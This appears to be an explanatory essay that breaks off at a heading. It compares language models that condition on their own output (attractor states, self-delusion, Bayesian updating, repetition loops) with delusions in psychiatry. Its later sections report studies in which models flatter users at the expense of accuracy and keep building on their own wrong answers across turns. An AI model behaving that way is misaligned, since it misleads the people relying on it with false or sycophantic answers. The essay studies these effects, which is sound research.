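# Self-reinforcing contexts in language models and the formation of delusions in people

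## Self-conditioning, attractors and delusions: what the words mean

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had two copies of its chatbot Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, with little instruction except that they were free to do as they liked. By the thirtieth turn, most of the conversations had moved to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit and strings of emoji, although nobody had intentionally trained the model to do this. Anthropic called this endpoint an "attractor state", a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

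The spiritual content is the least general feature of this case. A language model processes its own earlier words before it writes the next ones, so a long stretch of its own text might push it into a fixed frame, meaning an assumption about who is speaking, what is true or what is wanted that governs how it interprets everything that follows. If the frame shapes each new reply, and each reply then counts as support for the frame, the model's situation would be a little like that of a person with a delusion. Whether the likeness goes any further depends on what "attractor" and "delusion" mean, and people use both words loosely.

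### How a model comes to read its own output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words (a token averages about three quarters of an English word). Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A reply of 300 words takes about 400 of these rounds. The context is all the text given to the model in a round: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and whatever the model has written so far.

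Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns text into probabilities, and a conversation does not change them. So if a model behaves differently at turn fifty than at turn one, the difference comes from the context and from random sampling, and a new conversation with an empty context starts from the old behaviour again. Self-conditioning is the effect of the model's own earlier output, now part of its context, on what it writes later.

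Self-conditioning can begin with the first token. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled 20 answers to each of 61 prompts from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 of the prompts, the same input produced both true and false answers, at least two of each. Prompts with a false premise ("Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,") almost always produced both. Before the first token was sampled, the model's probabilities were identical in every run of a prompt because the input was the same. One token later, they had clearly separated in 23 of the 25 prompts that Akarlar analysed, and the internal states of the true and false runs kept moving apart over the next few tokens. Some separation is trivial, since different texts give different probabilities. But an early random draw could also lead the model to a false answer when it was able to produce a true one.

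### A toy model

The following model is an illustration with one moving part, and it describes no real system. Let p be the probability that a chatbot stays in some frame at a given turn, say the frame "this is a mystical conversation". Let L be the log-odds of p, that is, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Suppose that the chatbot looks only at its own last turn, and that

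L at the next turn = w(2p − 1).

The bracketed term ranges from −1 (certainly out of the frame) to +1 (certainly in it), and w is the weight of the last turn.

With w = 1, a chatbot that starts at p = 0.90 moves to 0.69, 0.59, 0.55, 0.52 and on towards 0.5, and every other start also leads to 0.5. With w = 4, a start at 0.55 moves to 0.60, 0.69, 0.82, 0.93, 0.97 and settles near 0.98, while a start at 0.45 follows the mirror image of that path and settles near 0.02. The behaviour changes at w = 2 because the bracket is about L/2 when p is close to 0.5. Each turn there multiplies L by about w/2, so a small lean in either direction shrinks if w is below 2 and grows if w is above 2.

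A fixed point is a state that the rule maps onto itself. With w = 4, the fixed points are 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. The one at 0.5 is unstable, because any small deviation from it grows. The other two are attractors, states that the system approaches from many starting points and returns to after a small push. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting points that end in it, so everything above 0.5 belongs to the basin of 0.98. The chatbot therefore returns to 0.98 after a push down to 0.60, but a push down to 0.40 puts it in the other basin, and it settles at 0.02.

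An attractor can also be a cycle, a set of states that the system visits in turn. With w = −4, the toy chatbot reverses itself every time and ends up alternating between 0.02 and 0.98. Real models do something similar when they repeatedly paraphrase their own output. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 15 rounds of paraphrasing on sentences from many sources and found that each version tended to resemble the one two steps earlier. A sentence about the filibuster went from "a safeguard to prevent" to "a protection to stop" and then back to "a safeguard". The alternation continued when they switched randomly among four prompts, and also when they rotated among four different models. Their procedure made the alternation a little more likely, since it kept the most probable of ten candidates at each round. But the model saw only the previous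 version each time, so a loop can have an attractor without a long context.

The toy rule can also include evidence, as a fixed amount added to L at every turn. Suppose the evidence counts against the frame at odds of about 2.7 to 1, which is a shift of −1. With w = 1, the chatbot follows the evidence and p settles near 0.16. With w = 4 and a start at 0.98, the same evidence lowers p only to about 0.90, however long it is repeated. If the odds rise to 3 to 1, the upper resting point disappears and p falls, slowly at first, to the lower one. A self-confirming frame of this kind can therefore look immovable until slightly stronger evidence overturns it completely.

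### Four claims and the evidence each needs

When someone writes that a conversation "fell into an attractor", they may mean that a behaviour persisted, that the conversation drifted, that many conversations ended in the same state, or that a conversation returns to that state after being moved away from it. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

Here, a behaviour persists if its occurrence at one turn makes it more likely at a later one, an effect called carryover. Repetition alone does not show carryover, since a user who likes poems may get one at turn three and another at turn nine without the first causing the second. To test for carryover, one can remove the first poem from the transcript, leave everything else unchanged, and count how often the later one still appears.

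Drift is movement in one direction. Showing it requires measuring something at each turn over many conversations and finding that the average keeps moving the same way. Persona drift, for example, is the claim that a model gradually departs from its trained assistant character. Drift alone is not evidence of self-confirmation, since the toy chatbot with w = 1 drifts steadily from 0.90 towards indifference.

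Convergence means that many different starts lead to the same endpoint, so evidence for it has to include starts that differ. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, turned each reply into a vector and subtracted the average for its topic. The conversations began in a shared region and then separated, with each model moving towards its own region. The pattern held when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", and selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in comparable places. These paths are better evidence than the paper's separation score. Ko and Geiping report that the score exceeds one for every model, but its formula cannot give less than one, and two identical clouds of points would score two.

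Even good evidence that a model's conversations converge doesn't show that self-conditioning is the cause. A model with a strong house style would end up in its own region whatever it had said before. To attribute the convergence to self-conditioning, researchers would have to replace the model's earlier turns with another writer's text and see whether it still ended up there. Ko and Geiping are right to call their regions "attractor-like", by analogy, because when they paired different models, the partners tended to pull each other out of their usual regions, some much more easily than others.

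The remaining claim is that a conversation returns to its endpoint after being disturbed and resists contrary evidence. It is the only claim that describes an attractor in the strict sense or something resembling a delusion. It is also the hardest to establish, because the experimenter has to let the conversation settle, insert something to disturb it, let it run for many more turns, and compare the result with an otherwise identical conversation that was not disturbed.

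Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, did this with GPT-4o-mini, feeding the model its own output for 30 steps and sorting the endings into clusters of similar text. When each step added to a growing transcript, two runs of the same prompt with no injected text ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Injecting about 40 tokens, roughly two sentences, was enough to make half of the runs end in a different cluster from their matched runs without the injection. The largest increase over the baseline was 32 percentage points, at 400 tokens.

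Few of the displaced runs stayed in their new cluster. In a loop that kept only the latest 12,000 characters, about 16% were in the new cluster both just after the injection and at the end. In a loop that kept its whole history, 75 to 80% of runs ended outside their original cluster after injections of 1,500 tokens.

The contrast shows a problem with the idea of return. In a transcript that keeps everything, the injected text permanently becomes part of the state, so the conversation's behaviour can return to what it was but its state cannot. In a transcript that drops old text, the behaviour may recover only because the injected text is no longer in the context, and not because of an attractor. An experimenter therefore has to know which text is still in the context when the measurement is made. Kaplanski's strongest injections were also written to fit the conversation and did not tell the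 model that it was wrong. Testing resistance to evidence requires a fact that contradicts the frame and that a fresh copy of the model accepts without the history.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. Akarlar copied activations from false runs into true ones and made up to 87.5% of them false. Copying from true runs into false ones made at most 33.3% true. Akarlar interprets this as a false basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. Each condition had 24 trials, and all three controls concerned copying from true runs into false ones. Fresh samples of the prompts used as a baseline were true only 10.4% of the time, so these prompts' tendency to produce false answers may explain part of the asymmetry.

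### What psychiatrists mean by a delusion

In 1913, the German psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers listed three marks of delusion, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives as a feeling of certainty, resistance to correction, and wrong or impossible content. The glossary of the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, still defines a delusion as a false belief about external reality that a person holds firmly despite obvious proof against it and the disagreement of nearly everyone else. The belief must also be one that the person's culture does not ordinarily accept. Elsewhere, the manual omits falsity and describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Critics have disputed every part of these definitions.

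Falsity is the weakest part of the definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Delusion* (2009) points out, a man may have the delusion that his wife is unfaithful and happen to be right. His belief is a delusion because of how he holds it. Psychiatrists do not seem to rely much on falsity either. In *Conceptual Frameworks and Diagnostic Judgment*, Cavieres, Arriagada and colleagues (2026) showed eight psychiatrists three invented cases. The psychiatrists were most confident about a belief that was impossible and that nothing in the patient's life made understandable. When a belief was merely false, fixed and unshared, several wanted to follow the patient for longer.

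Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, cites a study of people with schizophrenia whose conviction in their delusions varied within a single day and tended to be lower when they had been with other people. Flores also disputes that delusions are closed to evidence. One patient, known as LU, believed that she was dead. When her examiners asked how she had known that her grandmother was dead, she answered that her grandmother's eyes were closed and that her grandmother did not move. LU acknowledged that she herself was moving and talking, became less sure, and within a week the delusion seemed to have gone. Flores argues that people with delusions can still respond to evidence, but that strange experiences, motives and biases usually mask this capacity. *The paradox of delusions* notes that researchers also describe delusions as unduly swayed by very little evidence.

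The exemption for beliefs that a culture shares also has critics, because it rules out group delusions by definition. This matters for the comparison with models because two copies of a model in conversation form a small group whose members agree.

Most clinicians could still work with a core definition of a delusion as a belief that is held with great certainty, resists strong contrary evidence and is not explained by the person's culture. Resistance to evidence is the most important of these features. Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues (2026), in *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*, observe that forming a mistaken belief is ordinary, and that failing to revise it is perhaps what matters clinically.

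A delusion can resist evidence and still change for a time. The World Health Organization's definition in the ICD-11, as the French medical catalogue CISMeF reproduces it, covers beliefs that evidence does not change, or changes "only briefly". *‘An experience of meaning’*, a 20-year follow-up of people with psychosis, also describes many delusions as episodic, and psychotic illness as usually remitting and relapsing. A belief that goes away for an afternoon and then comes back is more like the toy chatbot climbing from 0.60 to 0.98 than like a belief that nothing can change.

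AI researchers use "hallucination" to mean something different from any of this. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. In a language model, it is a plausible but false statement, and a single answer to a single question can contain one. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "delusion" for a subset of these, the wrong answers in which the model's confidence exceeds its average confidence in its correct ones. They accounted for between 21% and 78% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors on a trivia test, depending on the measure of confidence. This definition captures certainty but leaves out most other features of a clinical delusion. Xu and colleagues did find that models asked to reconsider such answers tended to reaffirm them, which is closer to the clinical sense. But a request to reconsider provides no contrary evidence, and the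 error may come from the model's weights rather than from the conversation.

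## How a model's own text becomes evidence for what it says next

A page that begins as a legal contract usually continues as one, so anything that predicts the next word well must use the words so far to estimate what kind of text they belong to. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context. They proposed that every training document has a hidden concept that makes its parts cohere. A model that has learned to infer this concept can infer what a list of examples has in common in the same way.

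In this account, the probability of the next token is an average of the probabilities each concept gives it, weighted by how probable each concept is given the context. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) applies this to the model's own earlier tokens too, so the model's output can change the weights behind its next output. Researchers estimate these weights from output probabilities and call them the model's beliefs, without implying anything about an inner life.

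With two rival concepts, Bayes' rule is simplest in log-odds:

log-odds after the context = log-odds before it + log of the likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the context is under one concept than under the other. The prior, a concept's probability before the context is taken into account, determines the starting log-odds. Evidence adds up on this scale, but a large change in log-odds can be a small change in probability. For example, going from −6 to −3 raises the probability only from 0.002 to 0.05.

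### From slow evidence to a sudden switch

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this account into a formula and tested it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples, each containing a question about whether the model would say a particular statement and a yes or no answer. The answers all fitted a single persona, which was either a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. In each set of 1,000 questions, the persona's answer was "yes" to half and "no" to the rest, so a model could not match the persona by always giving the same answer. They then measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to a new question.

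They also used activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its internal activations. Here the direction was the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Their formula combines both influences:

log-odds of the persona = am + b + γN^(1 − α).

N is the number of examples, and b is the prior term, the log-odds with no examples and no steering. m is the strength of the steering, which is negative when the steering pushes away from the persona, and a converts m into log-odds. The last term is the evidence from the examples, where γ sets its strength and α discounts later examples. An ideal reasoner in this task would have α = 0, so every example would add the same amount. Bigelow and colleagues included the discount because earlier studies had found that a model's predictions improve more and more slowly as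 examples accumulate.

Suppose that b is −6, γ is 1.5, α is 0.5 and there is no steering. The evidence then grows with the square root of N:

| Examples (N) | Log-odds | Probability of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.5 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 9 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 36 | 3 | 0.95 |

The first four examples supply half of the evidence needed for even odds but barely change the answers. Most of the visible change comes between the ninth example and the twenty-fifth, even though each example adds less evidence than the one before it. The switch looks sudden because probability is an S-shaped function of log-odds.

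Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point, the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1 − α)).

In the example this is (6/1.5)² = 16. Steering that adds 1.5 to the log-odds lowers this number to 9, and subtracting 1.5 raises it to 25. Two models with slightly different priors could therefore change character at quite different points in the same conversation.

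For each persona, the researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to the model's average behaviour, then predicted its behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. Averaged over the five personas, the predictions correlated with the results at 0.98, and the predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results, although Qwen's crossover correlation was lower, at 0.91. The fit was also good for Llama-3.1-70B, which began to match a persona after only a few examples.

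This is an impressive fit for four numbers, but the held-out data came from the same personas and model, so the test shows only that the curve interpolates well, not that it could predict the crossover for a new persona. The formula also fails under very strong steering, where the answers fall back to chance, and steering had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini. A good fit does not establish that the model represents a hypothesis about who is speaking. Circuits that copy earlier answers might produce a similar curve, and only experiments on a model's internals can distinguish the two explanations.

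### When the evidence is the model's own

Bigelow and colleagues supplied the answers in their examples and formatted them as the assistant's side of a chat. The model would have received the same tokens if it had produced those answers itself, so the tokens don't show whether the answers came from an experimenter or the model.

Someone else's answer to a question about the world may contain information that the model lacks, but the model's own answer came from its weights, the earlier context and a random draw. If a model assigns a 30% probability to "the meeting is on Tuesday" and then samples it, the sentence is no reason to think Tuesday is more likely than before.

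Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analysed what goes wrong when a model treats its own actions as evidence about the world. In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model doesn't know where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of one half and picks, say, box 1. In its training data, whenever the expert opened box 1, the prize was there. If the model treats its own choice like the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is still one half.

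They call this a self-delusion. The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which in causal inference means setting a variable from outside. The model can then learn about the action's effects, such as what turns out to be in the box, but it can't use the action itself to infer the hidden facts that would have guided an expert.

Their other example shows how such an error can persist despite contrary evidence. A model imitates an expert at five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In one run of 20 rounds, a model that counted its own choices as the expert's settled on machine 3 almost immediately, although machine 1 was the best and only 5 of the 20 rounds paid out. In another run it chose machine 2 in 14 rounds, and in a third it found the best machine.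 When the model treated its choices as interventions, it had mostly settled on machine 1 by the end of all three runs.

Failure did not correct the deluded model because it counted its own choices as evidence, as if the expert had made them. The expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 if machine 3 is the best as if machine 1 is. A loss on machine 3 is three times as likely if machine 1 is the best as if machine 3 is. So when the deluded model chooses machine 3 and loses, it still doubles the odds that machine 3, rather than machine 1, is the best. A model that treats the choice as an intervention divides those odds by three after the same loss.

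Ortega and colleagues argue that language models can make the same mistake, because their own words enter the context in the same way as the user's. They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the context is clear and large when it is ambiguous. *Shaking the foundations* describes a remedy in which the model acts during training and an expert then shows what the right action would have been. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that later fine-tuning on the correct distribution can remove the delusion with little compute. Chatbots go through a great deal of training after they have learned to predict text, so researchers would need to measure how much of the problem remains in them.

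A model's own text is evidence about the document, although it adds no new information about the world. A document that says a meeting is on Tuesday will probably say so again. Individual words also tend to recur within a text, and *A Pólya Urn Document Language Model for Improved Information Retrieval* (2015) builds a model of documents around this tendency. A good text predictor should therefore raise the probability of whatever it has already written.

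A frame such as "this is a mystical conversation" is mostly a claim about the document, so the model's own mystical sentences are evidence for it. The model's enthusiastic replies are not evidence that a user has discovered a new law of physics, because that is a claim about the world. But both claims depend on the same next-token probabilities, so a reply that makes an enthusiastic document more likely also makes the next reply more likely to assert the discovery.

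### Commitment without error

A perfectly calibrated predictor would also lock into a frame, so a model that does this isn't necessarily overrating its own words. A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time.

Suppose a predictor has learned from sequences of coin tosses. Half of the sequences came entirely from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, and the other half entirely from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2. The predictor now generates a sequence by sampling from its own predictions, as a language model does.

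Suppose the first toss is heads. The predictor's belief, which is the probability that the sequence came from the heads-heavy coin, rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Another head would raise the belief to 0.94, and a tail would return it to 0.5. The expected next belief is therefore 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80, the same as the current belief.

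When a calibrated predictor samples from itself, its beliefs form a martingale, meaning that their expected next value equals their present value. This is because if the direction of the next change were predictable, the predictor's current beliefs should already reflect it.

But the belief in individual runs can change even when the average stays constant. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds by four. After ten tosses from an even start, the belief in one coin or the other exceeds 0.99 in about 88% of runs, and in the long run every sequence settles on one coin. Half of the runs settle on each coin, but among those that start with a head, 80% settle on the heads-heavy coin. The predictor never makes a mistake. Every sequence in its training data came from a single coin, and no one could tell from the tosses that the sequences it generates did not.

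The resulting commitment is also hard to reverse. Once the generated heads outnumber the tails by six, the odds are about 4,000 to 1, and a person adding real tosses would need six more tails than heads to bring them back to even. This resistance to real tosses is reasonable if the question is which coin fits the whole sequence. But if the question is which coin the person has in hand, the predictor should not have counted its own tosses as evidence, and the resistance is a delusion in Ortega and colleagues' sense.

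Sampling can also push a model further toward what it already favors. Setting the sampling temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities, making likely tokens even likelier. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. In the coin example, this raises the chance of a second head from 0.68 to 0.82. If the predictor still interprets each toss as an ordinary sample, its expected next belief is about 0.86, so its belief is no longer a martingale. The proportion of runs that end with the heads-heavy coin after a first head rises from 80% to about 90%. From an exactly even start, half of the runs still end with each coin, because sharpening strengthens an existing lean but does not determine its direction.

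Self-conditioning can therefore explain why a conversation between two copies of Claude would settle into some register and stay there. By itself, though, it would lead different conversations to different registers, and most of Claude's ended in the same one. Either the model must have given this ending a high probability from the start, or something must have pushed its beliefs the same way in run after run. Training is the obvious candidate, but the prompt or the sampling rule could be responsible. Text can also change in a regular way without any drift in the model's beliefs. Most letters end with a farewell, so a calibrated model of letters would give that ending a high probability from the first line and reach it nearly every time.

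### Urns, and what tips them over

Mathematicians know this behaviour from the Pólya urn, which starts with one black and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The proportion of black balls is a martingale that settles to a different value each time the process is run. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* notes that the values the limit takes "are not inherent in the reinforcement rule".

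Franchini (2025) notes in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* that draws from a Pólya urn have the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose bias someone picked at random beforehand, with every bias equally likely. A predictor that starts by treating every bias as equally likely, then samples from its own predictions and treats the samples as real tosses, is therefore exactly a Pólya urn. It ends up sure of one particular bias, even though no coin was tossed.

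Small changes to the drawing rule produce attractors. One such change is to raise the number of balls of each colour to a power before drawing. *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that the colours even out when the power is below 1 and that a single colour takes over when it is above 1. Temperature likewise raises a model's probabilities to a power, and a temperature of 0.5 corresponds to a power of 2.

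Franchini's review covers the general case, in which the chance of adding a black ball can be any function of the current proportion of black balls. The function has a fixed point wherever the chance equals the proportion. A fixed point is attracting if the chance is higher than the proportion just below that point and lower than the proportion just above it.

In one of Franchini's examples, customers choose between two products. Each asks three randomly chosen earlier customers and follows the majority with probability p. If p is below 5/6, the market always returns to an even split. At p = 0.9, the even split is unstable, and one product ends up with about 85% of the market, with early chance events determining which one. The toy chatbot with a weight of 4 had the same structure, whereas the plain Pólya urn has no preferred endpoint.

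### Do real models keep their beliefs steady?

How a language model updates determines whether it behaves like the plain urn or like one of the unstable ones. Findings on how models update are mixed, even when none of the evidence is the model's own text. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) gave models sequences of tosses from biased coins and found that they updated much as Bayes' rule requires, and that most of their errors came from poor priors.

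*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, which were shown 100 coin tosses one at a time in a running conversation. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5. The larger models separated the coins better but frequently overshot, giving predictions near 0 or 1 when the correct value was far from either. A model that overshoots like this and then samples from its own predictions would behave like an urn with a power above 1.

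The order of the tosses also affects a model's predictions, although it shouldn't when the tosses are independent. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) traced this effect to positional encoding, the part of the model's input that marks each token's position. They still found that the models' predictions were closer to a Bayesian reasoner's than to those of a simpler method that treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities.

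The important tests of self-conditioning have a model continue from its own samples. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4, a set of data and had them generate more. If a model's beliefs form a martingale, its average prediction should be the same before and after the generated data. With 50 real coin tosses and 25 generated ones, most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. With 100 generated tosses, more failed. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, nearly all failed even over a short run. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination" because the model changes its predictions by querying itself.

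If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, a run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one failure. Some of the drift on long runs may therefore come from occasional lapses that later text builds on, without any steady bias in how the model updates on its own text.

A more ordinary task gives a different pattern. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Llama-3.1-8B the same multiple-choice question, keeping its earlier answers in the context. Averaged over many runs, its answer probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues interpret the drift as a "burn-in" period, after which the model has a coherent belief.

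The accuracy figures are a reason for some caution about that interpretation. On a test of common sense, the model was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when the researchers took its answer from the long sequences. Starting each sequence with five answers that the model had given independently restored accuracy to 78%. So the model's beliefs did stabilise, but without those independent answers they stabilised at a lower accuracy. The prompt's sample output of mixed letters may have contributed, though Kim and colleagues report that the models used it only for layout. They also acknowledge that a stable average does not prove a martingale. The average would also be stable if each run had locked onto a different answer.

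Neither of these tests involves argument, where a model gives reasons and then conditions on them. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions on academic papers. Another model, GPT-4o, rated how strongly each step supported the conclusion, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper then used a regression to measure how well the current rating predicted the next change. In a martingale, the current rating doesn't predict the next change, so the slope is zero. A positive slope means that high ratings tend to go higher and low ones lower.

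The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt. On contested opinions it averaged 0.10 per step, so the change following a rating of 0.9 would typically be 0.04 higher than the change following a rating of 0.5. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. Random errors in the ratings cannot explain the result, because a rating that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, which makes the slope negative. If models tend to open cautiously and end firmly, that could explain some of it, because the first rating would understate what the model was going to conclude anyway. In forecasting, higher scores went with worse predictions, which suggests that the entrenchment is not only a matter of style.

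He and colleagues also had two copies of each model debate from opposing positions. On forecasting questions, most of the slopes were slightly negative, and none differed reliably from zero. Slopes were still mostly positive for contested opinions and paper reviews. Whether a model's own arguments entrench a belief seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

These tests are easy to confuse with a more general theorem in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which states that a model's cumulative prediction error is always a martingale. For each token in the vocabulary, this error is the number of times the model has sampled the token minus the sum of the probabilities the model gave it at each step. The expected change in the error is zero at every step because the software draws each token from those probabilities. The theorem holds even for a badly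 biased model, so it is not evidence that a model's beliefs are steady.

### Repetition loops

Language models sometimes repeat a sentence over and over. This is the oldest known form of self-reinforcement in these models, and it is much cruder than a frame. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that a sentence's probability rises with almost every repetition, whether researchers insert the repetitions or the model generates them.

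Researchers first looked to induction heads for the cause of repetition loops. These components find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Given "a b c d e c d e c d e", an induction head finds the earlier instances of "e" and raises the probability of "c", which followed them. Induction heads also help a model learn from examples in its context, so a loop is in a sense uncontrolled in-context learning.

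*Repetition Neurons* (2024) identified individual neurons that become active during repetition, some of them in the same layers as induction heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that disabling the strongest 3% of induction heads at the start of a loop sharply reduced repetition, but disabling more of them brought it back. Disabling a group of repetition neurons near the model's output reduced repetition by up to 40%.

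The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two separate mechanisms. One is a copying circuit that develops late in training and works with high confidence. The other is a kind of fallback that appears very early in training, in which the model's attention collapses onto uninformative tokens such as line breaks. This fallback can sustain a loop even when the prompt contains no repetition to copy.

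## How far past answers influence later ones

Repetition loops are easy to spot, but most effects of past answers on later ones would be subtler. A model that has made one mistake or refused one request might be only slightly more likely to do so again. To measure this effect, researchers need to estimate its size and how long it lasts, and rule out that the answers are alike only because the questions were.

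### Planting mistakes in a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a very simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in this test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

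Even a small, constant error rate would lead to a mistake in most long runs, so Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately by whether the model updated the total correctly. This accuracy also fell as the conversation went on. Either a longer context makes the task harder regardless of its content, or mistakes in the context lead to more mistakes.

To separate these explanations, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen proportion of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. These artificial histories were about equally long, so length can't explain a difference in accuracy between them. If accuracy has fallen by turn 100 even when every earlier answer is correct, length is the likely cause. Any further fall as the proportion of wrong answers rises must come from the wrong answers.

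Both effects appeared, but only the loss of accuracy over long histories shrank with model size. When the history was correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100. They still became less accurate as the planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation of a text, which, for a transcript full of wrong totals, may be another wrong total.

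This carryover is fairly general. The model gets worse at adding the next number, as if the frame were "this assistant is bad at sums". It doesn't stick to one particular false total the way a person with a delusion sticks to a particular belief.

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out their working before they answer, did not show this effect. With this "thinking" switched on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether every earlier answer was right or every one was wrong. Their working did not refer to the earlier answers. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, weakens the tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. Another is that the software deletes the working from earlier turns, so the model starts its reasoning afresh each turn.

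Prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step did not stop them from making more mistakes after a faulty history, and prompting them to recheck the previous total gave mixed results. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context worked better, but this task suits that remedy unusually well because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns.

### From one answer to the next

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether three behaviours carry over from one answer to later ones: hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question), refusal, and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy). They tested Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B with thinking, using two sets of questions for each behaviour. For every model and question set, they ran 100 conversations of 20 turns, in which each question resembled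 the one before it. They used simple text matching to classify whether each answer showed the behaviour, and found in a manual check that the classification was wrong about 6.5% of the time.

They then treated each conversation as a Markov chain with two states, behaviour present and behaviour absent, in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. On SORRY-Bench, a set of mostly harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after a non-refusal. The chance of staying in the same state is therefore 0.90 for refusal and 0.67 for non-refusal. The sum of these, 1.57, is called the trace. If the previous answer made no difference, the trace would be 1.

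The average trace was 1.31. It was 1.57 and 1.59 for the two refusal sets, but only 1.13 and 1.12 for hallucination. For sycophancy it was 1.33 when the user doubted a correct answer and 1.14 when the user confidently gave a wrong one. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had traces between 0.99 and 1.40 on hallucination and sycophancy. Simhi and colleagues did not test these two models on refusal, because their providers filter some requests separately.

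The trace minus 1 measures how much the previous answer changes the probability of a behaviour. For SORRY-Bench this is 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57. A behaviour can repeat often even when the previous answer has little effect. On the Natural Questions set, answers were wrong 74% of the time after a wrong answer and 62% of the time after a correct one. Simhi and colleagues interpret the 74% as hallucinations reinforcing later ones, but most of it is due to the difficulty of the questions.

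The same number determines how long the influence lasts. If p is the chance of a refusal at this turn, then on SORRY-Bench

p at the next turn = 0.90p + 0.33(1 − p) = 0.33 + 0.57p.

If two conversations have different values of p, the gap between those values at the next turn is 0.57 times the present gap, because the 0.33 is the same for both. The 0.57 is the chain's second eigenvalue, which in a two-state chain always equals the trace minus 1.

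With the average trace of 1.31, the multiplier is 0.31. The influence of an answer is therefore 31% after one turn, about 10% after two (0.31²) and about 3% after three (0.31³). It fades faster for hallucination, where it is below 2% after two turns, and more slowly for refusal, where it takes about seven turns to fall below 3%.

### Is "trapped" the right word?

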